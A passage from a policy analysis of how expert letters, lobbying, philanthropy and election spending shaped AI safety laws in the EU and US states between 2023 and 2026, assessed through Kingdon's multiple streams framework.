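On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed it. The signatories also wanted new regulators, auditing and certification, and tracking of both very capable systems and large stocks of computing power. No major laboratory announced a pause.

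The signatories had more success as problem brokers. On 17 April twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published a reply that rejected the letter's more alarmist passages but agreed that powerful AI required urgent political attention. They promised rules for foundation models within the Act and asked the leaders of the EU and the United States to convene a summit. Officials rarely say so directly what they are responding to. But Parliament's two lead negotiators had already proposed duties for general-purpose AI in mid-March, a week before the letter, so the letter raised the priority of a subject that was already under discussion in Brussels.

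The second statement, published by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023, was a single sentence. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it. It describes reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Because it proposed no policy, people who disagreed about regulation could sign the same text. The company leaders' signatures also made it hard for officials to dismiss the statement as an outsider's fear.

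Ursula von der Leyen read the sentence to the European Parliament in her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023, using it to argue for an international framework and for adopting the AI Act quickly. Her speech is firm evidence that the statement reached the top of the Commission, but much weaker evidence that it influenced the Act's contents, since the negotiations were already under way.

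Britain is the best candidate for a policy window that experts opened. The day after the statement came out, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said publicly that the government was looking at the risk very carefully. On 7 June he announced the Bletchley Park summit. No bill before Parliament required a summit, and no accident had prompted one. However, Sunak had met the heads of the leading laboratories on 24 May, before the statement, and ChatGPT had led governments to discuss AI. The statement probably helped focus the summit on extreme risks, but it is uncertain whether the summit would have happened without it.

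Officials sometimes cite influences other than expert advice. After President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

Opinion polls cannot show whether the letters or the technology itself raised public concern about AI. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. Both letters appeared between those dates, but so did GPT-4, and ChatGPT had come into mass use. Pew still found 50% in 2025, when the federal government was dismantling the previous administration's rules, so concern on that scale was not enough to keep regulation on the agenda. Distrust of companies does not lead directly to law either. In a 2023 survey of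 24,000 people in 21 countries, which Aaronson and Moreno cite, 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves.

Schiff found that public attention led Congress on AI's economic side but not on its ethics, which also gives little support to the view that public campaigns work. A letter signed by famous scientists may work differently, because legislators and their staff read it themselves.

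By September 2026 experts and campaigners were writing to legislators about specific clauses. ARI (2026) and its allies sent their letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, when negotiators were discussing a bill that would override state laws. Twenty organisations and five individuals signed it. They made three requests:

1. The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards.
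2. Independent auditors should examine advanced models, and audits should be compulsory.
3. Congress should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

The signatories included safety organisations such as FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The 2023 statement had relied on the authority of scientists and executives, whereas this letter showed senators which constituencies would object to a weak bill, so it mainly affected the politics stream.

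The three bills that remained in December fit the letter's requests fairly well. All of them preserve stronger state laws, and the SAFE AI draft includes government standards. But there are strong explanations other than the letter. OpenAI had endorsed mandatory audits the day before the letter, the July break-ins had already changed the debate, and Democrats won control of Congress in November. Two of the three bills also came from the House, while the letter went to the Senate. At most, the coalition used a policy window that the summer's incidents had opened.

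### Staff, donors and election money

Some experts work inside the offices that write laws. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, pays fellows with technical knowledge to work in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks. A fellow can explain a threshold to a member of Congress, suggest a witness or comment on a draft the same afternoon. This is probably one of the most effective ways to use a short policy window, and one of the hardest to document, because staff work on bills seldom becomes public.

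In October 2023 Politico described these fellowships as part of a network that had taken hold of Washington's AI debate. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), whose main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Critics in the article argued that the network had steered legislators towards speculative catastrophes and away from bias, privacy and market power. They also pointed to the network's ties to companies that licensing would protect from smaller rivals. Moskovitz, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic. Horizon says it takes no positions on policy and does not direct its fellows' work.

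Philanthropists fund research groups, reports and advocacy as well as fellowships. The Future of Life Institute could campaign on two continents partly because the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin had given it tokens that Politico later valued at $665 million.

Defenders of the network reply that industry spends far more. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted more than 450 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023. They spent about $957 million on lobbying that year, but that total includes lobbying on other issues, such as tax and defence contracts, so it greatly exaggerates the amount spent on AI. Politico reported in December 2023 that companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were also paying for a separate group of AI fellows in Congress.

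Neither side's argument settles who set the agenda. A small sum can matter a great deal if a donor spends it before others are interested, because the few people with a worked-out proposal have an advantage when a policy window opens. Safety groups had that advantage in 2023, which helps explain why biological weapons and loss of control became standard examples of danger in legal texts, ahead of discrimination. But the dates do not support the claim that the network put AI on the agenda. Congress turned to AI after ChatGPT's release, and offices took fellows partly because they suddenly needed people who understood the subject.

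Later events support the industry-power side of the argument. SB 1047 had a sponsor from the funded safety movement and passed both houses, but was vetoed after most large developers opposed it. The laws that governors signed had support from at least one leading developer. Safety donors therefore seem to have influenced how legislators understood the problem, while companies had more influence over how strict the law could be. Anthropic belongs to both groups, which blurs this distinction.

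Since 2025 the two sides have also fought through elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. In November it chose Alex Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target, while Governor Hochul was still deciding whether to sign his RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards.

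This spending acts on the politics stream by changing who holds office and by warning those already there. The effect of the warning is hard to measure. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act the month after the committee named Bores, but California's narrower law already gave her a reason to do so. Election money also makes it harder to build the broad coalitions that the Illinois vote depended on, because candidates who might have supported a modest law must now consider which side will spend against them.

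The ratings below concern influence on laws or official agendas, and they say nothing about the quality of the work itself.

| Activity | Main stream | Best case | Opened or exploited a window? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation replies | Policy | Warnings in 2021 that the draft AI Act overlooked general-purpose models | Neither at the time; they made the gap familiar before 2023 | Weak: the dates fit, but no official credited them |
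| Testimony | Policy | Licensing, from Altman's testimony in May 2023 to the senators' outline in September | Exploited, without producing a law | Moderate |
| Expert reports and drafting help | Policy | The California report and SB 53 | Exploited | Strong: the law and a committee analysis cite the report |
| Public statements by prominent experts | Problem | The extinction-risk statement of May 2023 | May have helped to open the window for the Bletchley summit; raised attention elsewhere | Moderate for attention, weak for legal duties |
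| Coalition letters | Politics | The letter to the Senate in September 2026 | At most exploited | Weak: several rival causes |
| Staff placements | Policy | Fellows in Congress from 2023 | Probably exploited | Weak: most of the work is private |
| Philanthropic funding | Policy and problem | Support for safety research and fellowships before ChatGPT | Neither directly; it prepared others to exploit windows | Moderate for the spending, weak for its effect |
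| Election spending | Politics | The campaign against Bores from November 2025 | Neither so far | Weak: too recent, with other explanations |

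## Other explanations: industry power, copying and timing

Analysis using the multiple streams framework finds that experts mostly used policy windows they had not opened. Three simpler explanations account for much of the same evidence. Companies may have decided what the laws could contain, legislators may have written existing company practices into law, or later legislatures may have copied earlier ones. Each explanation predicts something different about the legal texts.

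| Explanation | What it predicts about the texts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy windows | New duties appear soon after a change in problems or politics, and come from proposals already in circulation | Major duties appear with no such change, or from nowhere |
| Industry power | Drafts move towards what companies asked for, above all late in the process | Costly duties survive, or grow, against the companies' wishes |
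| Codifying practice | The laws require only what leading developers already do | Duties that no developer had taken on |
| Copying | Later laws repeat the first one's wording and numbers, including its arbitrary ones | Later laws depart from the model, or came first |

### Industry power

The economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and benefit most from it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which quotes him, adds that this tendency is stronger where technology changes fast, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions.

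The main evidence for Europe is in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, which the lobbying watchdog published in November 2023, before the final deal on the AI Act. It counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Industry and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society groups had 12, and academics and research institutes had one. Members of the European Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI by mid-October, two-thirds of them with industry, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022. (A later article by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) puts the corporate share of senior Commission meetings in 2023 at 78%, against 87% in the first count. It doesn't explain the difference.)

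The group also obtained companies' position papers from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests. Meta had sent member states a 134-page document in the four-column format that the negotiators used, with its own wording in the column where the agreed text would go. Microsoft updated its position on 13 October to ask for rules on only the most capable models, four days before the press reported that the Council was considering such a tier. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks.

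These figures are good evidence of unequal access, but they do not measure its effect. Parliament's busiest month for AI lobbying was March 2023, with 67 meetings, and three months later it adopted the strictest text on models that any institution had yet produced. Sources disagree about whether lobbying weakened that text, depending on which earlier draft they compare it with. Corporate Europe Observatory considers it a lobbying success because Parliament had dropped a plan to treat all general-purpose systems as high-risk. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025) treats the same text as proof that Parliament withstood the lobbying.

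Wang's study is an undergraduate thesis at Peking University. It uses process tracing, which reconstructs a sequence of events to find what caused the outcome, and asks why the EU softened its position between June and December 2023. It credits the European start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha more than the American giants. Wang tested three possible reasons for their success:

- **Access.** They had privileged access to their own governments. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries in about six months, including one with the chancellor. Wang found few records of American companies lobbying national governments directly.
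- **Message.** This did not explain the difference, because both groups of companies argued that strict rules would hurt Europe's competitiveness.
- **Credibility.** The start-ups supplied less technical information than Google or OpenAI, but politicians saw them as the voice of European innovation. Wang concedes that the evidence for this is indirect.

The first finding is the strongest, and Corporate Europe Observatory's later article supports it. Mistral's chief lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs and had called for more regulation while in office. After a dinner with President Macron, the founder of another French start-up wrote that the state had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before. Wang admits that limited access to EU documents left gaps in the causal chain, so the thesis shows a plausible route for influence but does not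 prove that each concession resulted from it.

Comparing the companies' requests with the final Act is a more direct test.

| Request | Result in the final Act |
|---|---|
| Microsoft: remove references to independent experts | Providers may test their models in-house |
| Microsoft: exempt models that are not on the market | Research and development before release mostly fall outside the Act |
| Google: reject the tier for advanced models | The tier stayed |
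| Microsoft, Google and Meta: drop the disclosure of copyrighted training data | A summary of training data stayed, without Parliament's specific mention of copyright |
| Aleph Alpha: regulate applications and leave models alone | Models have binding duties |
| France, Germany and Italy: rely on codes of conduct | Codes became a way to show compliance with binding duties |

Companies got the rules they wanted on who checks a model, but they failed to keep models out of the law. Corporate Europe Observatory objects that the negotiators deleted most of the duties Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights, and left only transparency rules for nearly every model. This is broadly right, and Mistral's chief executive called the result "perfectly manageable for us". But the four duties that remained for the strongest models were the closest to safety research.

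The compute threshold is harder to explain this way. Wang dates the first draft with a threshold of 10^26 operations to 20 November, a day after the joint paper by France, Germany and Italy, and sees the high threshold as a retreat. If companies had controlled the next step, the threshold should have stayed there or risen, but it fell to 10^25 in about two weeks. Wang and Corporate Europe Observatory both reply that even the lower threshold covered only GPT-4. But around twenty models had passed it by the end of 2024, and any company planning a larger training run could have foreseen this.

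A more careful version of the industry-power argument distinguishes between companies. A compute threshold of 10^25 spared the European start-ups at the time and caught their American rivals first. Mistral had asked for rules on only the most powerful models, and Microsoft had proposed a compute threshold in October. The 10^25 threshold may therefore have suited the start-ups, though nobody has documented that they asked for it.

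Lobbying continued after the Act passed. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, relays an April report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the Code. The final Code, published in July, still required outside evaluators, with exceptions. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 articles from around the time of the AI Act trilogues and three global AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. The most common was spreading stories such as "regulation stifles innovation". The count shows how familiar these tactics are but not how often they changed a clause, because articles about lobbying report failed attempts as well as successful ones.

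In the American states, industry power better explains which provisions failed than which laws passed. Developers' support or opposition explains much of what happened to SB 1047 and the audit clauses. But established companies that could write their own regulation would normally use it to burden newcomers, whereas the three state laws exempt smaller developers from the main duties. Large developers seem to have had a near-veto over the strictest clauses, but they did not choose when legislators would act, and most would have preferred no state law.

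### Codifying what companies already did

Companies had published safety frameworks before any legislature required them, so lawmakers may simply have made existing practices mandatory. CSIS finds that the approaches that became law "mirror industrial practice". It also cites a 2025 comparison by Oxford researchers that found the companies' frameworks and the European Code largely matched. Anthropic wrote a model text, its Frontier Model Transparency Framework, and offered it to legislators while the state bills were under discussion.

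However, the laws match companies' promises better than their practices at the time. CSIS collects several outside assessments. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. SaferAI's highest score for risk management was 34%. A tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. These bodies favour strict standards and probably grade severely. Even so, a company with a poor grade had substantial work to do to comply once its promises became enforceable.

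Some provisions also went beyond the companies' promises. Illinois audits, the European Code's outside evaluators and the unredacted frameworks that signatories send to the AI Office all subject a company's claims to outside scrutiny. CSIS finds that most of the laws and bills include incident reporting, while the industry's own texts do so inconsistently. In Europe, providers must provide documentation and adopt a copyright policy for models trained with about 10^23 operations or more, a hundredth of the threshold for the heavier duties.

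The American laws omitted one important promise that companies had made, the Seoul pledge not to deploy a model with intolerable risks, although New York's first RAISE Act had a similar ban. If legislators had only been codifying company practice, this pledge would have been an obvious one to include. Anthropic acted consistently with the pledge when it withheld its Mythos model in April 2026, but CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled the company to withhold it.

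Companies care whether a commitment is a promise or a legal duty because they can change a promise when it becomes burdensome. Codification explains the form of the American laws, especially the published safety framework, and why Anthropic could support them with little added burden. It can explain why one promise became law and another didn't only when combined with the industry account. It also doesn't explain the timing, since the frameworks had existed for about two years when Newsom signed SB 53.

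### How much did the other states copy?

Shared arbitrary numbers are the best sign of copying, because people drafting independently are unlikely to choose the same ones. Earlier American bills defined a catastrophe by 100 deaths. California cut this to 50 in the final text of SB 53, and New York and Illinois then used the same figure, as did a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630. SB 53 was also the first of these texts to list loss of control as a catastrophic risk, and the others added it later.

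New York's bill, the RAISE Act, changed the most. An earlier version covered models trained on a stronger model's outputs if their compute cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks this clause was a response to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. The final text dropped the clause. CSIS attributes such changes to a "lock-in effect": once California had a version that opponents could accept, the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards it.

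Copying from California's law therefore explains most of New York's definitions and nearly all of its main duty, which is to publish a framework. It doesn't explain where New York and Illinois departed from that law, such as the shorter reporting deadlines and the Illinois audits. New York also left out California's whistleblower protections. Copying also can't explain why both states were considering frontier bills before SB 53 had any rules for developers.

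Massachusetts had a close copy of California's text but had not enacted it by June 2026. Michigan's H.B. 4668 kept mandatory outside checks and was not close to approval. Every state legislature had access to a ready-made text, so its existence cannot explain why only two had enacted it by July 2026. Something local had to put the subject on the agenda and bring a governor's signature, as the framework's politics stream describes.

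Copying between the US and the EU was looser. The US executive order of October 2023 probably supplied the EU's first compute figure, but CSIS rejects the idea that the EU then exported its law. Experts told CSIS that SB 1047 would have seemed too burdensome even to strong European supporters of AI safety. CSIS prefers the term "coevolution", because many of the same people and firms took part in both processes. Rishi Bommasani, for example, was a lead writer of the California report and a vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency. Some of the civil society groups active in both places had the same philanthropic funders.

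### Is the framework too easy to confirm?

Coevolution fits poorly with Kingdon's framework, which assumes that the three streams of problems, proposals and politics develop separately. Anthropic was active in all three. It supplied evidence of danger by testing and then withholding its own model, offered legislators a draft framework, and funded a group that backs candidates who favour safeguards. *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) argues that large technology companies now exert influence within and across the streams, and adds a separate technology stream that these companies dominate. *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026) goes further and proposes a new type of actor with roles across streams, stages and policy fields.

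This is a sound criticism of the idea that different people work in each stream. But the streams can still move at different speeds, and Kingdon's account of timing depends only on that. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic had the evidence and the proposals while Washington was dismantling federal oversight, and the company's political activity could not change the politics.

A second criticism is that the framework is hard to prove wrong. If a law passes after a crisis, an analyst can say that the crisis opened a window, and if no law passes, that a stream was not ready or the window was too short. Researchers usually identify windows after the event and prefer to study laws that passed. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in their 2024 guide to research with the framework, acknowledge that scholars have measured its key concepts inconsistently, and they recommend ways to define and measure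 each one before looking for results.

The framework's defenders have also reduced it to the hypothesis that agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur pushes the proposal. Because the hypothesis is about likelihood, one failure cannot refute it, and researchers need many cases to test it. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach in new political contexts* (Shephard, Ellersiek and colleagues, 2021) begins this work by comparing 20 countries to see which combinations of conditions go with a given outcome. *Alive and Kicking at 40*, a survey of the field for the anniversary of Kingdon's book, describes further work on hypotheses, quantitative methods and the stages after an issue reaches the agenda. Nobody has yet done such a comparison for frontier AI laws, and it would be difficult with so few laws.

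Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, argues that the framework concentrates on ambiguity, where people frame the same facts in different ways, and neglects situations in which nobody has the knowledge a decision needs. This objection fits AI especially well. In late 2023 the EU's negotiators disagreed over how to frame general-purpose models, but they also didn't know what the next models would be able to do. A proposal written under those conditions can be popular and feasible but still wrong. The framework explains how a figure of 10^25 got into the law, but it gives no reason to expect that figure to still be good three years later.

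The failures of 2023 to 2026 are a fairer test of the rival accounts than the successes, because the accounts predict different outcomes for them. In 2023 Congress had public attention and willing company heads but no detailed bill, and it passed no AI safety legislation. Kingdon's framework predicts this, but a strong version of the industry account does not, unless OpenAI's request for licensing at the time was never serious.

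SB 1047 is harder to explain with policy windows. Under the original framework, the bill would count as a success because it reached the agenda. The veto can be explained either by a decision window, which was added to the framework later, or by the companies' opposition. The second explanation is simpler here and probably better.

None of these explanations easily accounts for Congress's failure to pass a law in 2026. The problem was visible, drafts were finished, the sponsors came from both parties, and OpenAI had endorsed compulsory audits, but no statute had followed by early December. So the leading companies' consent, which seemed to decide matters in Illinois, was not enough in Washington. The policy windows framework can accommodate this by adding institutional factors, such as committee chairs and the Senate's 60-vote rule, but each addition turns it further from a prediction into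 a checklist. It does make one forecast in advance, that the change of control in Congress in January 2027 will open a window.

### Did safety advocates move too early?

The policy researcher Anton Leicht accepted that ChatGPT had opened a policy window but argued that safety advocates misused it. He published this argument in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* on 3 December 2024, two months after the veto of SB 1047. He thought the window had been too small for the advocates' ambitions, and doubted that their efforts had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely.

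He starts from the fact that the most dangerous capabilities did not yet exist in 2023. Advocates therefore had to describe vivid future harms, such as AI-assisted pathogens, to get officials' attention. If those harms were slow to arrive, officials would trust the next warning less. Rules for future technology also bring paperwork and restrictions at once, while nobody's life visibly improves. That makes the rules unpopular and easier for opponents to organise against.

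The second part is that safety advocates had become associated with broad coalitions, such as the civil society groups that defended the whole AI Act, and so gained those coalitions' opponents. In California, critics kept opposing SB 1047 even after Wiener made concessions. Leicht expected these critics to be more effective next time because they now knew one another and knew which arguments worked.

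He would have spent the effort on institutions such as the British and American AI safety institutes, which had gained expertise and credibility with little resistance and could have made influential recommendations once the risks were more concrete. He acknowledged that the case for waiting is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, without smaller warnings first. He also conceded that anyone who believed 2023 was the only chance should have pushed harder.

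Parts of this argument have not held up. SB 53 became law ten months after the article, and Illinois's act followed the next summer with almost no votes against it. The veto of the earlier bill even helped, because it led to the second attempt. Broad alliances did not stop these bills from passing either, and SB 53's supporters included the kind of unions whose backing Leicht had seen as a liability in 2024.

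He was half right about what to expect from the opposition. It returned better organised and with far more money, and it weakened SB 53 but could not stop it. Its largest federal effort, a ban on state AI laws, failed in the Senate.

The warnings about biological weapons also held up better than he feared, since the companies' own tests supported them by mid-2025. Advocates may still have lost some credibility, since Trump administration officials dismissed safety concerns until Mythos appeared. But those officials had political reasons to do so whatever advocates had said in 2023.

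Leicht's strongest point about timing is that medium-sized incidents would raise awareness anyway. The break-ins of 2026 did so without help from any campaign, but they don't show that waiting would have been better. The proposals that members of Congress turned to that summer had come out of three years of bills, hearings and amendments. Advocates who had waited for the incidents would have had much less to offer. Leicht could answer that a well-funded institute might have prepared the drafts quietly, but its staff would not yet have known where the drafts would lose votes, because nobody would have opposed them in public.

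His judgement of how much the first window produced still stands. No American law in force bans the release of a model because it is too dangerous. The Biden order, which he thought was in peril, was revoked seven weeks after his article. He was also right that advocates had left the institutions exposed. The bill to give the American institute a legal basis stalled in the Senate in 2024, while the fight over SB 1047 took up much of the safety movement's attention. The renamed institute was still waiting for money from Congress when the government turned to it in June 2026 to review frontier models.
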